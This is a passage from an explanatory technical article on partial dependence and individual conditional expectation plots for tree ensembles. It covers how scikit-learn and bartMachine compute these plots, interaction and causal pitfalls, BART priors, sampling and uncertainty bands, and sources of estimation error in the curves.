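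The library also switches to the direct method if the user weights the rows or asks for individual curves, which show the prediction for each row separately. Only the direct method supports these options, and the switch can change the curve unexpectedly. In the 100-row example, the default plot for a random forest would slope upwards, but the average curve would be flat if the user also asked for individual curves.

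The direct method averages over the rows of the dataset that the analyst passes to the function. The traversal uses those rows only to choose the grid, and its weights always come from the training data. Suppose a model was trained on one hospital's records, and an analyst passes in records from a second hospital to see the curve for its patients. With boosted trees, the function uses the traversal by default, so the curve will be weighted by the first hospital's patients.

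For classifiers, the traversal plots the model's raw score, while the direct method plots the predicted probability if the model provides one. For scikit-learn's original boosting models, the traversal also leaves out boosting's initial prediction. This normally only shifts the whole curve up or down, but the curve is wrong if the analyst has chosen an initial prediction that varies from row to row.

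A separate fault made the traversal return incorrect values when the trees treated the plotted feature as categorical, according to the change log for scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), which was still in development in November. The new version uses the direct method for such features by default. Version 1.9.0, which scikit-learn (2026) released in June, lacks this correction, so its users need to select "brute" for them themselves.

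## Interactions, causes and what a curve can show

A partial dependence curve can be flat for a feature that affects every prediction, as in Apley and Zhu's example of a product. In a simple case, the model is f = x₁·x₂, and x₂ is +1 in half the rows and −1 in the other half. Raising x₁ by one raises the prediction by one in the first half and lowers it by one in the second. These changes cancel, so the average prediction stays at zero.

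Opposing effects rarely cancel exactly, but they partly cancel whenever a feature raises predictions for some rows and lowers them for others. The average curve then understates how strongly the model responds to the feature.

### One curve for every row

The direct method computes a prediction for each row at each grid point before averaging, so the predictions that can reveal cancellation are already available. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting these predictions without averaging them. Each row gets its own line, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, or individual curve for short. It shows how the model's prediction for that row changes with the plotted feature while the row's other features stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. For f = x₁·x₂, half of the lines rise and half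 fall, so the plot is a large X with a flat average through the middle. Friedman had suggested in 2001 drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen rows to see how much they differ from the average.

To test the idea, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with three features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, from the formula

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·1(x₃ ≥ 0) + noise

In one example, the response has a slope of −5 in x₂ when x₃ is negative and +5 otherwise. Boosted trees fitted to the data gave a nearly flat partial dependence on x₂, but the individual curves fell into two clear groups, one rising and one falling.

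If the plotted feature doesn't interact with any other, the individual curves are parallel. But when their heights vary a lot, differences in shape are hard to see. A centred plot subtracts from each curve its value at a chosen point, usually the feature's lowest value, so the curves all start at zero and spread apart if their shapes differ.

Goldstein and colleagues used a centred plot on data from a depression trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They fitted BART to the patients' depression scores after 15 weeks, with the treatment and 37 other features as inputs. The average curve for treatment was flat, but switching individual patients from therapy to the drug changed their predicted scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, a clinically important range. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better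 results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones, which partly explained the variation.

The colouring was necessary because individual curves can show that a feature interacts with another, but they don't show which other feature it interacts with. An analyst has to guess the other feature or try them one at a time. *VINE* (2019) points out that the lines also cover one another as the number of rows grows, which hides interesting curves. Plotting a random sample of rows makes the plot clearer but can leave out a small group that behaves differently.

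After centring, two curves that differ only in how far they jump at low values of the feature stay apart at all higher values, which can look like a disagreement everywhere. Goldstein and colleagues also plot estimated slopes, which show where the curves disagree. In their random forest for Boston house prices, the slopes for the age of the homes were near zero below an age value of about 60, while above it some were positive and others negative.

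### Two features at a time

If the analyst suspects that two particular features interact, a two-feature partial dependence plot can show how. For f = x₁·x₂, the plotted surface equals f itself, so averaging does not cancel any effects.

In Friedman's model of titanium content in garnets, based on 13,317 samples, the most influential features were the concentrations of gallium and zirconium. Their joint surface showed that the predicted titanium content hardly depended on either one when the other was at its lowest values, and that the effect of each grew as the other increased. A single curve for gallium averages over garnets with every level of zirconium, so it overstates gallium's effect where zirconium is scarce and understates it where zirconium is plentiful.

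A two-feature plot still averages over all the other features, so effects can cancel there too. If f = x₁·x₂·x₃ and x₃ is +1 or −1 equally often, the surface for x₁ and x₂ is flat. There are also many surfaces to check, since the garnet model's eleven features form 55 pairs. Each surface combines the two features' separate effects with their interaction, so the additive function x₁² + x₂² produces a bowl even though it has no interaction.

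Friedman proposed a numerical check of how close a model is to being additive or multiplicative in two groups of features. The analyst computes the partial dependence on the chosen features and, separately, on all the others, then looks up both values for every row. If the model is additive in the two groups, a weighted sum of these values reproduces its predictions exactly, apart from a constant. If the model is a product, multiplying the two values usually does. The correlation of the sum or product with the actual predictions measures how close the model is to that form.

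For the hand-built baseball tree, the partial dependence on years is 120 or 600, and on hits about 307 or 573. Over the six players, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0.94 with the tree's predictions, and their product has a correlation of 0.996. So the tree is nearer to a product, as with gallium and zirconium. The correlation of 0.94 is less reassuring than it seems, because the average jump of 480 for experience is wrong by 200 for every player.

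The product check also fails when effects cancel completely. If f = x₁·x₂ and x₂ is 1 and −1 equally often, the partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere. The product is then also zero and has no correlation with anything, even though the model is a perfect product.

### Ranking features by their average curves

Cancellation does further damage when analysts turn curves into importance scores. One common score is the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, which is zero for a flat curve and large for one that moves a lot. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, propose computing the standard deviation of each individual curve first and averaging afterwards. This takes the same predictions as the usual score. They compared the two on the formula from Goldstein and colleagues' simulation,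 without the noise and without fitting a model:

| Feature | Score from the average curve | Score from individual curves |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| x₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 |
| x₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 |

Ranking the inputs by their average curves puts x₁ first, although x₁ accounts for only about 0.3 percent of the output variance. An engineer who used this ranking to choose which inputs to drop would keep the wrong input.

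Similarly, in a model of the drag on aircraft wing sections, increasing one parameter of the lower surface raised the predicted drag at positive angles of attack and lowered it at smaller angles. The parameter's average curve therefore varied much less than the individual curves.

Palar and colleagues prove for several classes of function that the score from individual curves is always at least as large as the other score. By the triangle inequality, this holds for any model. They take equal scores as a sign of no interaction, but their proof includes a counterexample, since the scores are also equal for a product whose other factor is never negative. In the baseball tree, experience raises every player's predicted salary, so no effects cancel in the average and the scores are equal, even though experience interacts with hits.

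Their second measure, the variation in the individual scores from row to row, would detect this one. But it misses x₂ in the table, because the curves for x₂ are equally steep and differ only in direction, so the two measures need to be read together. If the scores agree, all the individual curves are stretched versions of one shape, facing the same way. If the individual scores also don't vary, the stretch is the same for every row, and the feature has no interactions. Neither measure identifies the other feature in an interaction, and both assume that the features are independent.

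### The model, the data and an intervention

Even when the curves are parallel and nothing cancels, it's easy to read too much into them. Suppose a teacher fits a model that predicts how many hours students studied from their grades, and the partial dependence curve rises. A reader might conclude any of the following:

- **About the model:** it predicts more hours of study for higher grades.
- **About the process that produced the data:** students with higher grades really did tend to study more.
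- **About an intervention:** giving students a few extra points would make them study more.

The claim about the model follows from the calculation alone. The claim about the students is true only if the model is accurate. The claim about extra points is false even if the model is accurate, because studying affects grades and not the other way round. The example comes from *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019), which uses it to distinguish equations that describe causes from equations that only predict.

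They also describe a case where the confusion could kill people. A model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because the hospital's policy was to send such patients straight to intensive care. Treating them less urgently because of the model's prediction would have taken away the care that improved their survival.

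*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that interpretation methods often conflate checking a model with learning about the world. The difference is clear when models fitted to the same data produce different curves. Zhao and Hastie fitted a random forest, boosted trees and BART to data on 398 cars and plotted predicted fuel economy against acceleration. The effect was small in all three, but its direction differed between models. Even if each curve correctly described its own model, they could not all be right about cars. Good predictions would be some reassurance, but *Partial Dependence through Stratification* (2019) notes that nobody has defined how accurate a model must be for its curves to be trustworthy.

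A flexible ensemble fitted to noisy data will usually contain some interactions that do not exist in the world. *Constructing Effective Machine Learning Models for the Sciences* (2022) makes this point about H statistics, which measure interaction using partial dependence functions. These statistics mean little until the analyst knows what values to expect when there is no interaction.

Goldstein and colleagues use a visual test, modelled on a police line-up, to check whether individual curves show a real interaction. They first fit a model in which the plotted feature has a purely additive effect. They add shuffled residuals to its predictions to create 19 artificial datasets, refit the original kind of model to each, and draw the curves. Then they hide the real plot among these 19. If there were no real interaction, a viewer would pick out the real plot by chance only one time in twenty.

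In the depression trial, the real plot was easy to spot. In a model of wine quality, the real plot for acidity was easily confused with one of the fakes, so the evidence for an interaction was modest. The depression result supports the claim that the effect of treatment varies among patients, but it doesn't confirm that marital status is the reason, since the test didn't check for an interaction with any particular variable.

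### When the curve is a causal effect

Padmanabhan and colleagues warn clinical researchers that partial dependence shows association and not cause and effect. That is the right default, but there is an exception, and it comes from what Zhao and Hastie call a "curious coincidence". The definition of partial dependence has the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment:

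E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] · p_C(x_C) dx_C

The left side is the average response if someone intervened to set the plotted feature to x_S for everybody. The right side is the partial dependence function, except that it uses the average response among cases with feature values (x_S, x_C) instead of the model's prediction f(x_S, x_C).

The curve therefore equals the effect of the intervention on three conditions:

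- The model's predictions match the true average response at every combination of features in the formula.
- The plotted feature does not affect any of the complement features.
- The complement features block every "back-door path", a chain of causal links between the plotted feature and the response that begins with an arrow into the plotted feature. Such a path usually runs through a common cause.

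An invented example makes it possible to break the conditions one at a time. Suppose weekly hours of exercise affect blood pressure both directly and by reducing weight:

weight = 90 − 2·exercise + noise

pressure = 60 + 0.5·weight + 0.5·age − exercise + noise

An extra hour lowers blood pressure by 1 directly. It also takes off two kilograms, which lowers blood pressure by another 1, so the total effect is −2. Older people exercise less, and each additional hour goes with being four years younger on average. If an analyst has a perfectly accurate model for whichever features it includes, the partial dependence on exercise is a straight line whose slope depends on that choice:

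| Features in the model | Slope per hour of exercise | What the slope measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, age | −2 | The total effect |
| Exercise | −4 | The total effect plus the effect of being younger |
| Exercise, age, weight | −1 | The effect that does not pass through weight |

The model with exercise and age meets all three conditions. Leaving out age opens a back-door path, because age affects both exercise and blood pressure. The curve for exercise then also includes the benefit of being younger.

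Adding weight breaks the condition that exercise must not affect a complement feature. Weight is a mediator, meaning it lies on the causal path from exercise to blood pressure. The calculation sets everyone's exercise to ten hours a week but leaves their weight unchanged, so the curve omits the half of the benefit that comes through weight. Because including weight makes the predictions more accurate, an analyst who chose among these models by accuracy alone would pick the third and report half the true effect.

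Including a feature that the response affects can make the curves even more misleading. If the data included the dose of blood-pressure medicine, which doctors set according to the patient's blood pressure, the model might rely mostly on the dose, and the curve for exercise could become almost flat.

The remedy is to choose features that suit the causal question. *Marginal integration for nonparametric causal inference* (2014) gives a special case in which it is enough to adjust for the direct causes of the feature that the intervention changes, provided the response is not one of them. In the example, this means adjusting for age.

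With real data, nobody can be sure that the list is complete. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery*, a study of keyhole gallbladder surgery, states that its data cannot test whether similar patients got one operation or the other as if at random. It judges this assumption by comparing its estimates with results from randomised trials, a check that is rarely available. The study also requires that patients of every kind had some chance of getting each operation. Similarly, a partial dependence curve may average over combinations of feature values that never occur.

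### Direct effects and what moves along with a feature

Sometimes the effect of interest is the one that bypasses the mediator. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that partial dependence plots show "natural direct effects" on the prediction, which are the changes that result when the plotted feature moves while the features it would normally affect keep their observed values. Taking the slope of −1 as a fact about blood pressure itself requires further assumptions. If diet affects both weight and blood pressure but is missing from the data, people of equal weight who exercise different amounts probably eat differently too, and the slope will reflect that. The back-door condition does not cover mediators, so *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) derives a broader condition for linear models that does.

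Loftus and colleagues also show that a partial dependence plot of a fitted ensemble can misrepresent a direct effect. In their simulation, parents' income raises school funding, which raises graduates' salaries, but income also lowers salaries directly. Over the full range of incomes, the direct effect on salary is −2.25 and the total effect is +4.5. They fitted a random forest to income and funding, and its partial dependence curve for income rose even though the direct effect is negative. This is probably because income and funding are so closely correlated that the forest could not separate their contributions. Loftus and colleagues propose plots that change mediators such as funding along with the plotted feature, but the analyst has to supply a model of how the features affect one another.

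Direct and total effects can also have opposite signs in real data. Zhao and Hastie examined house prices in 506 areas of Boston and found that prices tended to rise with distance from the city's employment centres. In a random forest that also used crime and other characteristics, the individual curves fell with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. Their explanation is that buyers will pay more to live near work if all else is equal, but other things differ too, and areas near the centres may, for example, have more crime. The partial dependence curve would mislead a planner who wanted to know what happens to prices farther out, but it might help a buyer comparing two otherwise similar areas.

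Zhao and Hastie argue that the causal reading is more plausible for air pollution in the same data, because pollution is unlikely to affect the other features. In all three of their ensembles, predicted prices barely changed with nitrogen oxides up to a level of about 0.67, then dropped. The individual curves from the random forest dropped together, so opposing effects were not cancelling out in the average. Even so, Zhao and Hastie left open whether pollution or some unmeasured difference between the areas caused the drop. They recommend treating such a curve as a hypothesis to test with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

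## Partial dependence in Bayesian additive regression trees

A random forest or a boosted model gives one prediction function, and so one partial dependence curve, with no indication of how far off it might be. BART gives a thousand or more functions, each reasonably compatible with the data. Each has its own curve, and the spread of the curves gives a band around their average. The band's meaning depends on how BART generates the functions.

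### The model and its prior

BART treats the response as a sum of m trees plus noise:

Y = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + g_m(x) + ε

Each g is a regression tree like the hand-built baseball tree. The noise ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently for every row. The formula allows one tree to grow large and contribute nearly all of the prediction. BART discourages this with a prior, a probability distribution over trees, leaf values and σ that it combines with the data.

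For the shape of a tree, Chipman and colleagues recommend that a node at depth d should split with probability

0.95 / (1 + d)²

where the top of the tree has depth 0. The top node therefore splits 95 percent of the time, a node one level down about 24 percent of the time, and a node below that about 11 percent. A tree has exactly two leaves if the top node splits and neither of the next two does, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.55. Trees with three leaves have a prior probability of 0.28, and only 3 percent have five or more. The feature and the threshold for each split are equally likely to be any of those available.

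These probabilities are only a prior, and the data can outweigh them. When Chipman and colleagues allowed just one tree in a simulated example, trees with 17 leaves had considerable posterior probability.

The prior for the leaf values keeps each tree's contribution small. After shifting the response so that its range is centred on zero, every leaf value has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation

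τ = (highest response − lowest response) / (2k√m)

By default, k is 2 and m is 200. The six baseball players' salaries run from 100 to 820 (in thousands of dollars), so τ is 720/(4 × 14.1), or about 12.7. One tree typically moves a predicted salary by ten or twenty thousand dollars, while the hand-built tree moved it by hundreds of thousands. The sum of 200 leaf values, one from each tree, has a standard deviation of 180. Before fitting, BART therefore puts about 95 percent probability on a predicted salary between 100 and 820, the observed range.

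The prior for σ also comes from the data. By default it puts 90 percent probability on σ being smaller than the residual standard deviation of an ordinary linear regression. Strictly, a prior should not depend on the responses it will help to explain. Chipman and colleagues concede that they give up some Bayesian coherence, but they cared more about avoiding a prior that conflicts badly with the data.

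### Refitting one tree at a time

The prior and the data together determine a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible set of trees. There are far too many sets to list, so BART samples from the posterior with a random walk. It starts with m trees that have no splits, and then goes through them in turn, doing the following for each tree:

1. Subtract the other trees' predictions from the responses. The remainder is what this tree has to explain.
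2. Propose a random change to the tree. In the original version, this means splitting a leaf (25 percent of the time), merging two leaves (25 percent), changing a splitting rule (40 percent) or swapping the rules of a node and the node below it (10 percent). The better the changed tree fits the remainder, and the more probable it is under the prior, the more likely the sampler is to accept it.
3. Draw new leaf values at random, given the remainder and the prior.

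After the last tree, the sampler draws a new value of σ and goes back to the first tree.

The leaf draw shows how strongly the prior holds each tree back. Suppose one of 200 trees puts the four longest-serving baseball players in the same leaf, the other trees' predictions are too low for them by 30 on average, and σ is currently 60. The new leaf value then comes from a normal distribution whose mean is

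30 × 4 / (4 + σ²/τ²) = 30 × 4 / (4 + 22.2) ≈ 4.6

and whose standard deviation is about 11.7. So the tree makes up only about 15 percent of the shortfall on average, and it may well make the shortfall worse. Chipman and colleagues compare this prior to the shrinking of each tree's contribution in boosting. But boosting never returns to a tree once it has added it, and BART revises every tree on every pass.

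Each pass through the trees produces a complete prediction function, called a posterior draw. The early draws still reflect the starting point, so the software discards them as "burn-in" and keeps the rest. Default settings differ between packages. BayesTree, from BART's inventors, uses 200 trees, discards 100 draws and keeps 1,000, according to R-universe's *Package 'BayesTree'*. The R package that Kapelner and Bleich (2013) present in *bartMachine* uses 50 trees, discards 250 draws and keeps 1,000. They found that 50 trees often predict about as well as 200 and need much less time and memory.

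The individual trees in a draw are hardly worth examining, because many different sets of trees add up to the same function. A tree can also grow and then collapse to a single leaf as others take over its share of the fit. Partial dependence avoids this problem because it uses only the sum of the trees.

### A curve for every draw

Chipman and colleagues apply Friedman's average to each draw separately, which gives one curve per draw. At each grid value, they plot the mean of these curves and use their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95 percent band. The band is pointwise because they calculate it separately at each grid value.

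The band describes uncertainty about an average. In a plot for horsepower, it shows where the average prediction for these cars would probably lie if they all had 100 horsepower. An interval for the price of a single car would also need to include the noise ε. The band also treats the n rows as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would come from another sample of cars with different complement features. This matters little if the plotted feature doesn't interact with the others, because a different mix of cars would then only shift the whole curve up or down.

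The order of the averaging and the percentiles matters a good deal. Kapelner and Bleich's paper describes the reverse order, in which the analyst finds a percentile of the draws for each row and then averages these percentiles over the rows. Two rows and three draws are enough to show the difference at a single grid value:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
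| Prediction for row A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Prediction for row B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of the two rows | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If we use the full range instead of percentiles, the draw-by-draw band runs from 2 to 2, because all three functions average 2 across the rows, even though their predictions for each row differ. Averaging the rows' minimums and maximums separately gives a band from 1 to 3, which fairly summarizes the uncertainty in the individual predictions but not in the partial dependence curve.

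If row B's draws were 1, 2 and 3 like row A's, both bands would run from 1 to 3. In general, the two agree when the predictions for all rows rise and fall together from draw to draw, and the row-by-row band is wider when they don't. With 160 rows whose predictions varied independently and equally, it would be more than twelve times as wide. Real predictions come from shared trees, so the gap is usually smaller than that. (For percentiles, unlike the full range, it is possible to construct odd distributions where the row-by-row band is the narrower one, but it would be surprising to meet them in practice.)

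The 2023 release of the bartMachine software follows Chipman and colleagues' procedure rather than the one the paper describes. Its plotting code, in *bart package plots*, first averages the rows within each draw and then takes the mean and percentiles across draws. The manual for version 1.4.2, *Package {bartMachine}* (Kapelner and Bleich, 2026), still lists the separate averages for each draw among the plotting function's results, so the current version very probably works the same way. An analyst who reprogrammed the plot from the paper's description would get the same curve, because the order of the two averages makes no difference, but the band would usually be too wide.

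With 11 grid points, 160 rows, 200 trees and 1,000 draws, computing all the curves takes 352 million tree traversals. Keeping fewer draws reduces this number. RDocumentation's page for pgbart, another BART package, suggests keeping one in ten, for example. Neighbouring draws tend to be similar, so this loses less information than it seems to.

bartMachine also lets the user average over a random fraction of the rows, and here the 2023 code has a trap. It picks a new random subset at every grid value. Neighbouring points on the curve then describe different sets of rows, and the curve can move up and down even if the plotted feature has no effect. Using one subset for the whole curve, as an analyst can do by hand, would avoid this.

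### Horsepower and stroke

Kapelner and Bleich demonstrate their plots on the prices of 201 cars from 1985, or 160 after leaving out those with missing values. The response is the natural logarithm of the price, and the 25 features include two that they recoded from categories to numbers. They used cross-validation to choose a model with 200 trees and k = 2. Each plot has points at every 10th percentile of the feature from the 10th to the 90th, and at the 5th and 95th. Straight lines join the points, and the plot includes a 95 percent band.

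Kapelner and Bleich say the curve for horsepower rises by about $1,000 over most of the range, but the vertical axis is in log price, where a given rise means a given percentage. Predictions for the first seven cars range from 9.49 to 10.06, or about $13,300 to $23,400. A rise that adds $1,000 to the cheapest of these would add about $1,760 to the most expensive. Because the curve averages log prices, converting its height back to dollars gives a geometric mean. For two cars predicted to cost $5,000 and $20,000, the geometric mean is $10,000, while the average price is $12,500.

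Either way, the effect of horsepower is modest. When Kapelner and Bleich tested the model on held-out cars, its typical error was about 0.17 in log price, or 18 percent, more than the whole rise from low to high horsepower. The band around the curve could still be narrow, because an average can be estimated precisely even when errors for individual cars are large.

Powerful cars may cost much more than weak ones even if the curve for horsepower is modest, because many of the features carry similar information. The model split more often on a car's width than on any other feature, yet when Kapelner and Bleich shuffled the width column and refitted the model, the fit did not get significantly worse, presumably because length, weight and other features could stand in for it. Horsepower probably shares its influence with engine size in the same way. If a price difference is due mainly to horsepower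 in some draws and mainly to engine size in others, the average curve for each will have a moderate slope, and each band will be wider than it would be if the other feature were absent.

The second published curve is for stroke, the distance a piston travels in its cylinder. Kapelner and Bleich describe the effect as very small but nonlinear. They take this as confirmation that stroke is unimportant, as the model's infrequent splits on it had suggested. They are probably right, though only individual curves could rule out opposite effects that cancel. The nonlinearity is harder to interpret because the curve has only eleven points and a pointwise band cannot show whether a small bend is real.

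### Yes-or-no responses

When the response is yes or no, a sum of trees cannot be the probability itself, because the sum could be negative or greater than 1. BART instead uses

P(Y = 1) = Φ(G(x))

where G is the sum of trees and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The values of G are probits. A probit of 0 is a probability of 0.5, a probit of 1 is 0.84, and a probit of 2 is 0.98. The default prior puts G between −3 and 3 about 95 percent of the time, which covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.999. Noise no longer needs its own prior, since the model fixes σ at 1. During sampling, each row gets a hidden numerical response, positive for a yes and negative for a no, and the trees are fitted to these numbers as before.

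Averaging probits and averaging probabilities give different curves. Suppose that at some grid value, half the rows have a probit of 0 and half have a probit of 2. The average probit is 1, which converts to a probability of 0.84. But the rows' probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. If the outcome is a disease, the average probability gives the predicted number of cases, 74 per hundred people.

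bartMachine plots the average probit. The 2023 code converts every prediction from a probability to a probit before averaging, and the current manual gives the vertical axis in probits. Passing the finished curve through Φ would therefore give 0.84 in this example. An analyst who wants 0.74 has to get the predicted probabilities for each draw, which the package can supply, and average those.

The probit scale, however, is better for seeing how the model uses a feature. If G is additive, averaging probits recovers the plotted feature's contribution exactly, while averaging probabilities mixes it with the spread of the other features. Probabilities are still better for estimating how common an outcome would be.

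Kapelner and Bleich's example is a model of diabetes in 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had the disease. The partial dependence curve for blood glucose is close to a straight line in probits, but the risk added by each extra unit of glucose varies along that line. Going from a probit of 0 to 1 adds 34 percentage points, and going from 2 to 3 adds about 2.

The direction of the curve also needs checking. According to its manual, bartMachine treats the first category of the response as the positive one. R orders categories alphabetically by default, which puts "No" before "Yes". With that coding, the plot would show the probit of not having diabetes, and a falling curve would mean a rising risk of diabetes.

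### When to trust the bands

Chipman and colleagues tested BART on a formula that Friedman had devised in 1991:

y = 10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

Chipman and colleagues simulated 100 rows with ten independent features, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, of which the last five had no effect. Because the formula behind the data is known, the correct partial dependence curves can be calculated. Those for x₄ and x₅ are straight lines with slopes of 10 and 5, and the one for x₃ is a U. The curve for x₁ climbs from 0 to about 7.2 when x₁ is near 0.74 and then dips to 6.4, because x₁ interacts with x₂. Chipman and colleagues judged all ten of BART's estimated curves consistent with the formula, including the flat ones.

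Chipman and colleagues also checked how often the intervals contained the true value. Across more than 200 simulated datasets, 90 percent intervals for individual predictions contained it 87 percent of the time for training rows and 93 percent for new ones. These results are encouraging, but they cover individual predictions, not partial dependence curves, and the simulated data had independent features and exactly the kind of noise that BART assumes. Chipman and colleagues warn that coverage may be lower at extreme feature values, where the prior pulls predictions towards the middle.

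The bands also depend on the sampler having explored the posterior properly. A sampler mixes well if its draws soon stop depending on where it started and cover each region of the posterior in the right proportion. If it mixes badly, it can stay among similar functions for thousands of draws. The curves will then resemble one another, and the band will be too narrow, understating the posterior uncertainty.

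In 2010, Chipman and colleagues found that restarting the BART sampler gave "remarkably similar results", so they ran one long chain instead of several separate ones. On Friedman's formula, the predictions from two runs had a correlation of 0.9994. On a drug-discovery dataset with 14,687 compounds in the training half, four runs also agreed closely, but each ran for 250,000 iterations, 200 times the bartMachine default.

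Later theory is less reassuring. Ronen, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART*, prove that the number of steps the sampler needs to mix can grow exponentially with the number of rows. The proof covers a sampler with a single tree and only some of the usual moves. It doesn't refute the claim by Chipman and colleagues, who had already noted that single-tree samplers get stuck and that using many trees helps dramatically. But Ronen and colleagues also simulated full BART and found that mixing slowed as the data grew. They recommend running more chains for larger datasets.

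*On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2024) extends the theory to sums of trees. It gives lower bounds on the time the sampler needs when the number of trees is limited, and an upper bound for additive models when there are at least twice as many trees as possible structures for a single tree. These results support the intuition that more trees make it easier for the sampler to move around, but the upper bound does not cover BART as people normally run it. With ten features and 100 thresholds for each, there are 1,000 possible trees with just one split, so the upper bound would require more than 2,000 trees, at least ten times the usual number.

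Slow mixing does not prove that a particular partial dependence curve is wrong, because the sampler may be moving slowly between sets of trees that all add up to nearly the same function. The practical test is to run several chains from different random starts and compare their curves and bands. If, at one grid value, the first chain's band runs from 1.9 to 2.1 and the second's from 2.4 to 2.6, both bands understate the uncertainty. Pooling the draws gives a wider band that reflects the uncertainty better, but the gap between the chains suggests that both need to run for longer.

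Kapelner and Bleich write in the current bartMachine manual that the sampler "gets locked into local modes at times". The package can fit ten models to the same data and average their predictions. When it uses several processor cores, it runs a separate chain on each. With four cores and the default settings, a plot combines four chains of 250 draws each. The package's convergence plots track σ, the rate of accepted changes and the size of the trees, but not the partial dependence curve. They can therefore look fine even when the curves from separate chains differ.

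Even with perfect sampling, BART's intervals would still depend on its assumptions about noise. For the default car-price model, a test narrowly rejected normally distributed errors (p = 0.046), and Kapelner and Bleich advise caution about intervals in such cases. Dependence between rows can do more harm. BART treats every row as separate evidence, but neighbouring places often share influences that are missing from the data. If 100 households come from ten villages, and everyone in a village has the same unexplained deviation, there are only ten independent deviations. A band that treats them as 100 could be about three times too narrow. Work on BARTSIMP, a version of BART for spatial data, found that ordinary BART's bands were too narrow for data of this kind. Chipman and colleagues note that the sampler can include terms for such shared effects with one extra step per pass.

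The band also assumes a fixed number of trees. Chipman and colleagues considered giving this number a prior, but fixed it at 200 to save computing time. Infinite BART, from November 2025, revisits the question. On Friedman's formula, changing the number of trees and the other settings made little difference to the predictions as long as there were more than a few trees. The defaults did much worse when Chipman and colleagues added 990 irrelevant features to the original ten, still with 100 rows. Their median error was 1.48, compared with 0.99 when cross-validation chose the settings, and it often chose 50 trees. Refitting the model with 50 and with 200 trees and comparing the bands is an easy precaution, especially when the data have many more features than rows.

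## Wiggly curves and estimation error

Curves from tree ensembles are rarely smooth, and their bumps may not reflect real patterns. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical researcher who trains a random forest to predict heart disease from the records of 918 patients. The predicted risk rises with age, but the curve has a small bump between 50 and 55. (The curve is a conditional average rather than a partial dependence curve, but bumps raise the same problem in both.) People of that age may have an unusual risk, but the bump could also come from the steps in the trees' predictions, from which patients the researcher averaged over, or from which patients were in the training data.

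### Where a bump can come from

Trees predict in steps, so they turn a smooth slope into a staircase. Steps alone can explain flat stretches and sudden jumps, but not a dip in a rising curve. Suppose the response rises steadily with a single feature and has no noise. Each leaf of a tree then averages higher responses than the leaf to its left, so the staircase only goes up, and so does the average of many such trees in a random forest. A false dip therefore has another cause, usually noise in the response.

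Averaging over a finite set of rows adds error. At any grid value, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the rows' predictions divided by the square root of the number of rows. If the predictions for 400 rows have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.1.

This error usually affects the curve's height more than its shape. If the plotted feature doesn't interact with the others, a different sample of rows only moves the whole curve up or down. Averaging also can't produce a dip unless some of the individual curves dip, provided the same rows are used at every grid value. Some software, such as bartMachine, can pick new rows at each value.

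Refit variance is how much the curve changes when the analyst retrains the model on another sample from the same source. For example, a table of house sales might include only five 45-year-old houses, three of which sold for far more than their features would suggest. A flexible ensemble may raise its predictions around that age, creating a bump in the curve. Another sample would contain different houses, and the bump might vanish or turn into a dip. Averaging over more rows would not help, because the error is in the model itself.

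The spread of the individual curves measures none of these errors. It shows how much the model's predictions differ between rows, and they would differ even if the model were perfect. Agreement among the curves doesn't make a bump more credible either, because they all come from the same model. If the ensemble has learned a false bump at 45 years and the feature doesn't interact with any other, all 10,000 individual curves will have the same bump.

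Many plotting programs fit the vertical axis to the curve, which can make a trivial bump look important. In a model of house prices, a curve that moves between $300,000 and $301,000 fills its panel as completely as one that moves between $200,000 and $500,000. Drawing all the features on one vertical scale prevents this, and if that scale spans the range of the model's predictions, it also shows how much each feature matters.

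### One model's curve and the average over refits

To measure a curve's error, an analyst must first define the true curve. Molnar and colleagues define it as the partial dependence of the true function f, which gives the average response at every combination of features. They can compute it only in simulations, where they choose f themselves.

They also distinguish the curve of one fitted model from the expected refit curve, which is the average over all the models that the same learning method would produce from different training samples. If f̂ is the fitted model, the mean squared error at a grid value x splits into two parts:

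E[(PD_f(x) − PD_f̂(x))²] = (PD_f(x) − E[PD_f̂(x)])² + Var[PD_f̂(x)]

The first part is the squared bias, which is the squared distance from the true curve to the expected refit curve. The second is the refit variance. Suppose the true risk at age 50 is 0.40, and the curves from many refits average 0.43 there with a standard deviation of 0.04. The bias is then 0.03, and the mean squared error is 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025. Its square root, 0.05, is the typical error of a single model's curve. Averaging over many independent refits would remove the variance but leave the bias of 0.03.

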